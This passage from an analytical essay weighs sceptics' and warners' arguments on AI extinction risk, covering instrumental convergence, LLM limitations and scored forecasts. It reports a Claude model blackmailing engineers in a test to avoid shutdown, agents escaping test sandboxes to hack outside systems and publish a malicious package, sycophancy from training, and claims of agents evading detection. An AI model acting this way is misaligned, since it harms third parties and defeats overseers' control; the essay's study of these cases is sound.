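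They disagreed mainly about whether people would have time to correct mistakes. LeCun granted that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity with objectives that were "(somehow) un-modifiable". Instrumental convergence is one reason they might be. A machine that fetches coffee will fetch less of it if somebody gives it a different objective, so it has the same reason to prevent that change as to prevent a shutdown. Bengio, who was trying to mediate, worried that as machines grew more powerful, mistakes would become more damaging and leave less time to react.

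Bengio also suspected that the two sides differed over how much safety was enough. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance that people would solve the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1 per cent risk. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. A person could be 99.9 per cent confident of a solution and still want a great deal of money spent on reducing that risk.

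Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, said in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air" on both sides. Turner thought they should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine will learn to seek power. Russell's robot shows only that a harmless-sounding goal can make a harmful plan optimal. For an example of a claim about probability, suppose a machine's situation can end in four ways, one of which is being switched off. If each ending is equally likely to suit the machine's goal best, the machine has reason to stay on in three cases out of four. But engineers do not pick goals at random, so the real proportion depends on what training produces.

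### What training puts into a machine

In 2019 LeCun could fairly say that almost no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system to meet an objective, and it then carried out its task without using the objective again. Melanie Mitchell told The Hub in 2023 that AI systems had no agency or desires, and that people find it hard not to see goals in a machine that speaks our language. Her claim differs from LeCun's because he was predicting which goals engineers would give future machines, while she was denying that present machines had any.

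Mitchell may well be right that nothing in an LLM feels like wanting, but Russell's robot does not feel anything either. In his blog post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explained that he says a system "seeks" something in the same sense that people say a plant seeks sunlight. Training by trial and error leaves the system behaving as if it were pursuing whatever earned rewards, and describing it this way is useful because it predicts what the system will do. The warning therefore does not depend on inner experience, if that is what Mitchell was denying. If her claim was about behaviour, it was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds, because companies now sell AI agents, which work through long tasks using software and other tools.

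Bengio's post is also relevant to LeCun's premise that a machine has only the objectives people build into it. Once a model has learned to imitate human writing, developers train it by reinforcement, rewarding it for reasoning correctly, completing tasks with tools, and giving answers that human raters approve of. The developers choose the rewards, but they do not directly choose the behaviour that results. For example, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their approval has produced flattery that no developer intended.

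Something similar may be true of self-preservation. Tests have produced a few examples. In one, reported by Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid a shutdown. Bengio suggested that this happens partly because staying in operation helps with almost any task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and partly because the model learned from human writing, in which people often try to survive and control their circumstances. The second cause is a possible answer to Zador and LeCun, since a machine that never went through natural selection may still pick up some of its results by imitating humans, who did.

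Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses, and a blackmail attempt in an artificial test is weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere. LeCun could also accept both explanations, since he has long thought LLMs unsafe and wants to replace them with a design that has explicit objectives. His premise may be true of that design, but it is a poor description of the systems companies have built.

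### Turbojets and the demand for agents

LeCun's comparison with turbojets makes a good point. Nobody could have worked out in advance everything that makes a jet engine safe, because engineers learned much of it by building engines. LeCun told The Hub that this work took enormous resources and that people can now fly with complete peace of mind. He expected safe AI to be "a difficult, arduous engineering project" of the same sort. In the 2019 debate he acknowledged that there would be mistakes along the way, and recalled that early jetliners had lost their wings.

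By October 2026 LeCun was even more confident. Park (2026) reported from Seoul, in the Korean-language *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI development, given proper safety standards, was safer than building jets. He was arguing against proposals to slow AI down, which Altman and Amodei had recently discussed. He again ruled out a sudden leap, this time arguing that progress comes gradually in many separate fields.

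The history of aviation is less reassuring than he suggests. Engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left everyone else alive to investigate. They will learn from small AI accidents in the same way. The method fails only for an accident that nobody survives or can reverse, which is the kind at issue. His condition about safety standards is also important. Tegmark told The Hub that drug companies had once asked the public to trust them too, and that scandals had led governments to require proof of safety before a medicine went on sale. Someone who took the turbojet seriously as a model might want similar rules for AI.

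LeCun also told The Hub that companies had no incentive to build dangerous machines, because people would not want them. This is true when the danger falls on the customer, as it does with an unreliable jet engine, but less so when it falls on strangers or comes years later. Economists call such harms externalities, and Russell pointed out in 2019 that they are the same as the harms a badly specified objective leaves out.

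Demand for agency itself is also strong, because a system that books a trip saves more work than one that only answers questions about travel. Bengio said in 2025 that companies were investing heavily in agents because that was where they could make "the fast buck", and according to Goldman he described the pressure to automate work as "irresistible". The same pressure drives Tegmark's scenario in which people hand over their decisions to stay competitive. That scenario does not require any machine to want power, so the orangutan example does not count against it.

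Competition also gives some support to the researchers who rejected the warnings, because customers want agents that do as they are told. A company whose product deletes customers' files will lose those customers to a rival. Competition therefore discourages disobedience that customers can see, but it does much less to discourage faults that appear rarely, or only in systems more capable than those on sale.

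### Whether the warners confused intelligence with domination

Zador and LeCun accused people who fear a takeover of conflating intelligence with the drive to dominate. Much science fiction does conflate the two, and some of the people warning of extinction have spoken loosely enough to invite the criticism. Tegmark told The Hub that "intelligence gives power", which sounds like the confusion LeCun means, although none of the three scenarios Tegmark gave at the Munk Debate requires a machine that wants power for its own sake. Russell never conflated intelligence with a drive to dominate. He said in the 2019 debate that the behaviour he feared had nothing to do with giving machines emotions about survival or power, and that LeCun was answering an argument Russell had not made.

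LeCun and Bengio argued again in October 2023, but hardly mentioned domination. In a Facebook post, LeCun had urged the "silent majority" of AI scientists, those who trusted the technology, to speak up. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design a powerful AI system that was safe, and that the problem needed major investment. LeCun thought safety already received plenty of money, and that researchers should design safe systems instead of imagining catastrophes. They also disagreed about releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Bengio compared it to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. Jason Eisner, a researcher at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, sided with Bengio on that point.

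Bengio's later work is even harder to reconcile with the accusation. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a system called Scientist AI. As Goldman describes it, the system would be built to understand the world without acting in it. Researchers would train it to give truthful answers and to state how probable they are. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to please or persuade anyone. A person who believed that intelligence brings a will to dominate would have no reason to attempt this. Bengio's project depends on capability being separable from agency, and he thinks the danger comes with agency.

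Bengio and LeCun have in some ways moved closer together. By January 2026 Bengio said his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", and that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. Each man now has a design he believes would be safe, but neither has yet shown that his works at human level. Bengio also suggests using Scientist AI to watch over more powerful agents, much like the guard machine LeCun proposed in 2019. Bengio doubted that idea at the time because networks that judge other networks tend to be biased. His own guard would differ in having no objective that might conflict with its job.

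Bengio's difficulty is that agency may be easy to add. Somebody could build an agent from a truthful, goalless system by asking it which action was most likely to produce a certain result, having a simple program carry out the answer, and repeating the process. Bengio accepts that a safe method could still become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands, and LawZero has a board of prominent outsiders partly for that reason. His position is therefore less reassuring than LeCun's, even on the technical question where they are closest. LeCun expects the industry to adopt a safe design because it will be the better product, while Bengio sees companies investing heavily in the kind of system he thinks unsafe.

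### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test of its hacking skills and entered an outside organisation's systems.

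LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories did not understand cybersecurity. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. The agents should have been in sandboxes, and in his opinion the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed.

Much of this is correct, and the incidents show no sign of a drive to dominate. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident from January. The testers had given Claude a fictional target and told it to retrieve hidden information. They had also told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if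 the tests had been properly isolated. It also found that the models pursued only the exercise, never worked with other agents, and never tried to conceal what they had done. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

But the testers had asked the agents to attack a simulated target, and the agents did not do exactly that. In July Anthropic took a view similar to LeCun's, describing the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless, meaning they kept working on the task even when this could do harm.

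The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where real systems installed it. When the researchers later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do damage, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Two other models did somewhat better. One attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, but did so much less often in reruns that hinted it had no authorisation. The other originally stopped as soon as it identified the target as real, but continued in most reruns.

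The models' behavior in these episodes looks more like that of Russell's robot than that of a chimpanzee. Mythos 5 tried to get money and an online account because it needed them for the next step toward an unrelated goal, and harm to strangers was a side effect. The resemblance is limited, because the models did not resist a shutdown or try to gain lasting control, and they sought resources only for the exercise. That fits LeCun's observation that such subgoals disappear once the task is done.

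A leaky sandbox also doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a more secure sandbox would not have prevented the series of unauthorised actions it took.

Bengio drew a different lesson from the year's incidents as a whole. He wrote of agents that had tried to evade detection and had coordinated toward goals nobody had given them. Anthropic found neither behaviour in its own four cases. Like LeCun, Bengio held the companies responsible, but he did not think better security would be enough, because he traced the agents' behaviour to the way companies train their models. He expected it to become more severe as the models became more capable. Anthropic's view falls between the two. It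 has strengthened its test environments, but it says a model should behave properly even when other defences fail.

The incidents also test the turbojet analogy in a small way. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is the kind of improvement LeCun predicts. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, and the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. It is hard to know what they would do if they believed otherwise, a difficulty that does not arise in testing a jet engine. Anthropic responded to the discovery by adding monitoring, changing its training and calling for the industry as a whole to control its pace. It did not stop building models of this kind, although LeCun's fourth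 premise might suggest that it would.

All of this comes from a company assessing its own products, although its September findings were harsher than its July ones, and it has engaged the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate independently. METR had separately examined Anthropic's August report on the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave. Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

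LeCun therefore reached much the same conclusion about present systems as METR, saying in Seoul that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. His larger argument was meant to show that machines would remain safe after they became smart enough. METR's reassurance does not support that argument, because it holds only while the models remain limited. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

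## The argument that current AI lacks essential abilities, and how its forecasts fared

Several sceptics expected AI models to stay limited for a long time because they thought no amount of text could teach an LLM certain important things. LeCun and Sutton used this argument only against LLMs and expected another kind of machine to reach human level. Melanie Mitchell doubted that any machine would do so soon.

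### What text leaves out

In 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligent behaviour requires understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that LLMs had none of these, or had them only in a primitive form. An LLM divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. LeCun said that people work out what they mean before they find the words, whereas an LLM skips that stage and produces one word after another. He gave the example of a mathematical concept, which he thinks about in the same way whether he then explains it in French or in English.

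LeCun also compared the amount of data used to train LLMs with the amount a young child takes in through sight. The LLMs of the time were trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he put the capacity of the optic nerve at roughly 20 megabytes per second. That gives about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times the LLMs' training data. He concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing the world, and that little of it appears in text because nobody needs to explain what everyone already knows.

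Fridman objected that a byte of language may be far more informative than a byte of vision. If someone knocks over a cup and a friend jokes about it, the joke conveys that cups fall and break, and a trillion such remarks might add up to a model of gravity. LeCun disagreed, but his byte count does not settle the question, because most of what an eye sends to the brain repeats what it sent a moment earlier.

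LeCun's better evidence came from robots. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation from spring 2023, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and any ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher, while no machine could do either. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess is easier for computers than the things small children do without effort. Part of the reason is that a program can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's group at Meta tried for ten years to train systems to predict video pixel by pixel, and he called the results a failure. He now prefers systems that predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore details such as the texture of the carpet. In the interview LeCun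 and Manyika (2026), he said that anyone who could make learning from video work could do everything, but that it had turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

LeCun also argued that LLMs reason poorly because they spend the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. But he acknowledged that a longer answer uses more computation, and developers now use this in "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer and so can spend longer on harder problems. LeCun said that an LLM that generates many candidate answers and keeps the best is searching in a "horribly inefficient way". This is an objection to how much computation the method uses, and companies have been willing to supply that computation.

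### Whether errors accumulate

LeCun's most mathematical argument is about long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent of one another, and that nothing written later can repair them. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1 per cent error rate per token. An answer of 100 tokens then has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004 per cent chance. LeCun told Fridman that the independence of errors was "a very strong assumption", but he still concluded that the drift was exponential.

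Arbuzov and colleagues think that the formula fails partly because tokens are not equally important. In the studies they review, only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens really depend on distant parts of the text, and grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. They therefore give the *k* important tokens their own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*₁)ᵏ × (1 − *e*₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *e*₁ is the error rate for important tokens and *e*₂ is the much lower rate for the others, which they expect to approach zero as the text gets longer. If a long answer contains only a few more important decisions than a short one, it is only slightly less reliable. They admit that nobody has yet measured all these quantities together on one benchmark, so the formula is plausible, but they have not shown that it fits.

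Models can also correct themselves. If a model with a 1 per cent error rate per token catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance of being right falls to 37 per cent after about 10,000 tokens instead of 100. The chance still falls exponentially, but too slowly to rule out most useful work. There is some evidence that models can detect their own mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when the digits before it were correct, although the last digit can be worked out without them. The models must have registered in some form whether the earlier digits were right.

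Errors may also make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which mistakes left in the text raise the failure rate at each later step, but does not fit it to data. How far a mistake's effects spread depends on the kind of text. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a mistake in computer code tends to affect only nearby lines, while an early mistake in a poem can spoil the whole poem.

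LeCun's formula therefore assumes that a model never goes back to correct its errors, so it is a poor guide to models that do. It matters even less when something outside the model can check the answer. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and a reliable checker rejects the failures. With 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99 per cent. No comparable checker exists for most questions about politics, medicine or how to run a business.

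### Parrots and imitators

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors made a different argument in *Stochastic Parrots*. They distinguished the form of language, the words themselves, from its meaning, which depends on what a speaker is trying to convey. They argued that an LLM has had access only to form. It puts words together according to how probable the combinations are, and the reader finds meaning in the result. Melanie Mitchell discussed the phrase "stochastic parrots" with Arvind Narayanan at Princeton in spring 2025, in a conversation published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. She explained it as the idea that AI recombines its training data without comprehension. She was not sure that asking whether machines really think was meaningful, because nobody has a scientific definition of thinking.

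The parrot argument is a good reason not to trust a chatbot merely because it is fluent, but a much weaker reason to expect machines to stop improving. If an LLM proves a new theorem, a defender of the argument can reply that proving theorems evidently does not require understanding. That may be right, but then a lack of understanding puts no clear limit on what a machine can do, and the 2023 warnings were about what machines might do.

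Sutton told Patel that LLMs learn what a person did in a given situation, while an intelligent agent learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. He did not count predicting the next word as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he said, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the system has nothing to learn from during a conversation. When a user's reply differs from the one an LLM predicted, the LLM's network does not change. Sutton thought LLMs therefore lack the most basic kind of learning, which even squirrels have, and he said that understanding a squirrel would get researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

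Patel replied that people learn a great deal by imitation. An Arctic hunter, for example, has to copy older hunters, because no one could work out alone how to catch a seal and prepare the meat safely. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. Patel also pointed out that companies now also train LLMs by trial and error, and that one trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics was different, because a proof gives the system a real goal and can be found by working out the consequences of assumptions, while facts about the physical world have to be learned from the world.

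Sutton also doubted that an LLM was a good place to start. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general learning methods that use large amounts of computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. LLMs use enormous amounts of computation but also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn purely from experience to overtake them. His precedent was AlphaZero, which became better at Go than AlphaGo after its designers stopped using human games.

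### The forecasts, scored

The table applies the same rule to both sides' forecasts. A forecast that something will never happen is wrong once it happens, a forecast with a date is right or wrong when the date arrives, and any other forecast remains open.

| Forecast | Made by | Due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | LeCun, 2022 | Never | Wrong |
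| Autoregressive LLMs "will disappear" within five years | LeCun, to The Hub, June 2023 | June 2028 | Open, but going badly |
| AI systems that plan their answers will have a design extremely different from LLMs | LeCun, to Fridman, 2024 | "the next few years" | Open, but going badly |
| Human-level AI may come after another 30 to 50 years of progress | Ng, with LeCun, 2023 | 2053 to 2073 | Open |
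| Human-like AI has a one-in-four chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2040 | Sutton, to BetaKit, 2025 | 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| AI will soon make radiologists obsolete | Hinton, 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Wrong |
| Superhuman AI may arrive "in two years, or maybe even next year" | Tegmark, citing others, to The Hub, June 2023 | June 2025 | Wrong |
| Machines may overtake people in as little as five years | Hinton, May 2023 | 2028 | Open |
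| Researchers may find AI's missing ingredients in a few years, or in decades | Bengio, to The Hub, June 2023 | None | Too broad to score |

LeCun gave the example of the table in an earlier interview with Fridman, before ChatGPT existed. If he puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, and said that even a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this". Chatbots now answer this question correctly. This is an imperfect test of his claim, because many newer models also train on images, and because transcripts of the interview have since put the explanation into text. But the example was a poor choice from the start, because if LeCun can explain something in a sentence, a model can learn it from a sentence. His argument is more plausible for skills that people can't put into words, such as how to stand up from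 a chair, which he also mentioned to Fridman.

LeCun's prediction that LLMs will disappear has about eighteen months left. He could defend it by counting reasoning models as the replacement, since he told The Hub that the new systems would be able to reason and plan. But *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he still considered LLMs a dead end, so he doesn't seem to think they have been replaced. He made a safer claim in a 2025 talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, when he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Developers now also use a great deal of trial-and-error training, so if they reached human level with an LLM, LeCun could still say that they had not *just* scaled it up.

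Results in mathematics are the strongest evidence against his view of reasoning. In 2024 he said that LLMs "certainly can't plan" and could only repeat templates from their training when faced with an unfamiliar situation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis,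 the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

Mitchell and Narayanan had warned against reading too much into AI's exam results, because a lawyer does not spend the day answering bar-exam questions. That is a good objection to exams, but it doesn't apply to proving an open conjecture, which is work that mathematicians do.

Sutton's position fits these results better than LeCun's. He had treated mathematics as a separate case in 2025, before the famous problems were solved, and the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models is close to what he recommended. But the results count against his view that an LLM is the wrong place to begin. His odds can't be tested yet, and a single outcome will be weak evidence of their accuracy. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower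 score is better. If human-like AI arrives by 2030, Sutton's 25 per cent will score 0.56, and if it does not, 0.06. A forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way.

Among those who issued the warnings, Hinton made the clearest failed forecast. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Narayanan thought that AI researchers make this mistake because they choose a benchmark that measures a small part of a job, see the scores rise, and forget the job's many other tasks. Tegmark was reporting what "many people" thought about superhuman AI, but he used their view to argue that the matter was "very imminent", so it is fair to count this as a failed forecast too.

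LeCun underestimated what LLMs would do with words and symbols, while Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would replace a profession. But people remember famous mistakes better than correct guesses, so these examples are not a reliable sample of either side's judgement.

### LeCun's answer in Seoul

LeCun responded to some of this on 12 October 2026. Park quoted him as saying that current AI only replays humanity's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report on the same visit, gives his reason. He said that prediction works well in coding and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that no robot could yet do a task without training for it, and no car could drive itself everywhere a person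 can.

He was right about the robots and the cars. Driverless taxis work in some cities, but they have had far more practice than a teenager and still can't drive everywhere a teenager can. He used this example in 2022 and again in 2023, and it has held up better than anything else he said about the limits of AI.

LeCun's exception for mathematics is harder to reconcile with his earlier views. In a 2024 interview with Fridman, he used mathematics as his example of the thinking that LLMs leave out, though he could cite Moravec's paradox, since he also said that computers can easily solve integrals. "Predictable sequences" also seems an odd description of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. A better explanation for the progress in mathematics and software is that proofs and programs are easy to check, so developers can reward a model for getting them right and discard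 its failures. The next few years should help to decide between this explanation and LeCun's. If this one is right, AI should next improve fastest wherever people can build a reliable check, which might include some engineering and laboratory work. If LeCun's is right, progress should stall outside mathematics and software until someone builds a different kind of system.

### What would change their minds

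In 2023, Griffiths asked LeCun what he would have to see to become as concerned as Hinton. LeCun replied that Hinton had recently realised that progress was faster than he had thought, and that he, LeCun, did not believe an intelligent system would necessarily dominate. He named no result that would worry him. He was more specific when an audience member at his conversation with Ng asked what would justify a pause. He said that if a small trial of a product caused real harm, its makers should stop deploying it, but that governments should not halt AI research. Ng added that governments could order companies to shut down their servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus.

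This is a kind of test, but it can only detect harm after it has happened. Something close to this happened in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. LeCun blamed badly built sandboxes, and told Forlini that autumn he had "zero concerns" about human extinction.

LeCun's view of how safe LLMs are does seem to have changed. In 2023 he called them intrinsically unsafe. In 2024 he told Fridman that fine-tuning (extra training on good answers) might cover 80 per cent of the questions people ask but could never cover the rest. In Seoul he said that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He may have meant only that fine-tuning works well enough for today's models. Even so, he became less worried about LLMs while they became much more capable than he had expected.

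Sutton told Patel that nobody had expected neural networks to be so effective at language, and that this had surprised and impressed him. It did not change his opinion of LLMs as a route to intelligence. He said that he was "content being out of sync with my field", perhaps for decades, because he had occasionally been right before. That is reasonable for a scientist with an unpopular research programme, since somebody should pursue the ideas that most people have given up on. But it means that outsiders should not expect him to change his mind soon after the evidence changes.

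Mitchell readily revised her examples. In one, she had asked a chatbot to draw a room without an elephant, and it drew a room with one and assured her that no elephant was there. When Narayanan mentioned that Google and OpenAI had just released systems that seemed not to have this problem, she replied, "I have to update my talk every three days now." She still thought that AI had no memory of its own experiences and no good sense of when it was wrong. Neither she nor Ng named a result that would change their minds about extinction. Ng did admit that he had twice expected too much of AI, with self-driving cars and with a robot he had hoped would load dishwashers. This may help explain why he later distrusted other people's predictions.

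### From capability to danger

A mistaken forecast about capability weakens a sceptic's case only if the case relied on it. Mitchell's case relied heavily on her view that there was no evidence AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace people. Ng used his forecast of 30 to 50 years to argue that a six-month pause would be pointless, and that argument is weaker if the true figure is ten. Sutton expects machines to surpass people, so faster progress gives him no reason to change his opinion of the danger.

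LeCun's argument that machines will not want to dominate does not depend on any date, so the results in mathematics do not affect it. But his view that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe was reassuring only as long as they could not reach human level. If they do, human-level AI will use a design he considers unsafe.

His exception for software is also large. A system that has never handled a physical object can still act directly on other computers, and AI companies use software to build the next generation of AI. Tegmark told The Hub that after GPT-4 learned to write code, the idea of AI that improves itself "feels a lot less abstract".

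LeCun's point about the physical world is still somewhat reassuring. Machines that can't mine copper or repair a power line need people to keep them running, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. This dependence makes a deliberate takeover less likely while robots remain this limited. It does much less to prevent an unplanned disaster, or one that a person causes with AI's help. A model can also be very good at proving theorems without pursuing any goal beyond the proof, so AI's successes in 2026 are not in themselves evidence that it is dangerous.

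The same reasoning applies to the people who issued the warnings. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to distrust his dates, including his suggestion that machines might overtake people by 2028, but it is weak evidence about whether people could control such machines once they existed. Bengio wanted protective work to start whatever the date, and pointed out that people had spent decades doing very little about climate change. Anyone who reasons as he does would give almost no weight to Tegmark's missed date, and would be only modestly reassured even by Ng's 30 years.

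## The argument that the warners had left their field of competence

One objection to the 2023 warnings is that experts on neural networks went beyond their expertise when they told the public what might happen to civilisation. On this view, they repeated on a larger scale the mistake Hinton made in 2016, when he predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists. He understood as well as anyone how a neural network could learn to read a scan, but he knew much less about the rest of a radiologist's work or how hospitals decide whom to train and employ.

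Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) defines trespassers as people who are competent to judge questions in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea, found no such effects and dismissed him as a crackpot. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. This definition does not require prizes or correct answers, so Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even where he was wrong.

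Applied to the warnings, the charge runs as follows:

1. Skill at building neural networks is not skill at predicting what will happen to a society.
2. The warnings are predictions about what will happen to society.
3. So a Turing Award gives the warners no special authority to make them.

Research on learning supports the first premise. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had been taught how water bends light adjusted faster than the others when the experimenters changed the depth. But children in Brazil who did sums easily while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar sums on paper at school. Skills carry over best between tasks that closely resemble each other, and designing a neural network does not much resemble forecasting how governments will behave.

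The second premise is only partly true. Of the five claims that make up the warning, the first two (that AI will exceed human ability, and that it could pursue ends of its own) are largely about machines. The third, that people would fail to prevent this, is about both engineers and institutions. The last two also depend on biology, war, politics and ethics. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI could cause human extinction is also a hybridized question. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that Hinton and Bengio have real authority on part of the question, and that the public may be wrong to extend it to the rest.

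### Cho and the "hero scientists"

Kyunghyun Cho made a similar complaint to VentureBeat in June 2023. He said he had "immense respect" for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, all of whom he had worked with, but he objected to how other people were using their names. Thousands of researchers had built the field together over decades, he said, and no scientist had ever built AGI by working alone in a laboratory for twenty years. But the story of the "hero scientist" had come back, and he thought this was why the open letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He used to find such stories harmless fun, and now thought they did damage.

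He also said that judging risk means making personal choices about how likely each possible future is and how good or bad it would be. "These are not like the hard sciences," he said, and he thought it perfectly fine for individual scientists to choose differently.

His argument is stronger for the second choice than for the first. Expertise in computer science doesn't determine how much someone should mind if machines succeed us, as Sutton's cheerfulness about it shows. A probability is also a personal judgement, but people can often check it afterwards. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way, because there is no series of similar events to compare it with.

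Cho applied the same idea to himself. He said he did not really tell people how dangerous he thought AI was, because he was just one person and "My authority is not well-calibrated." He seems to have meant that listeners could not tell how much weight his opinion deserved. He had never signed a petition and did not want to organise an opposing one, because he thought it would be ridiculous to announce that there was absolutely no way a rogue AI could turn everyone into paperclips. He preferred to show his students work with small but tangible benefits, and was spending half his own time designing drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech.

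Sutton's motto that there are no authorities in science, from his conversation with Linke, is more sweeping. Taken literally, it would give the public no reason to listen to Sutton either, yet the press introduced him as the new Turing Award winner when it reported his dismissal of the "doomers". Cho's version is easier to apply, because under it experts have some authority and the question is how far that authority extends.

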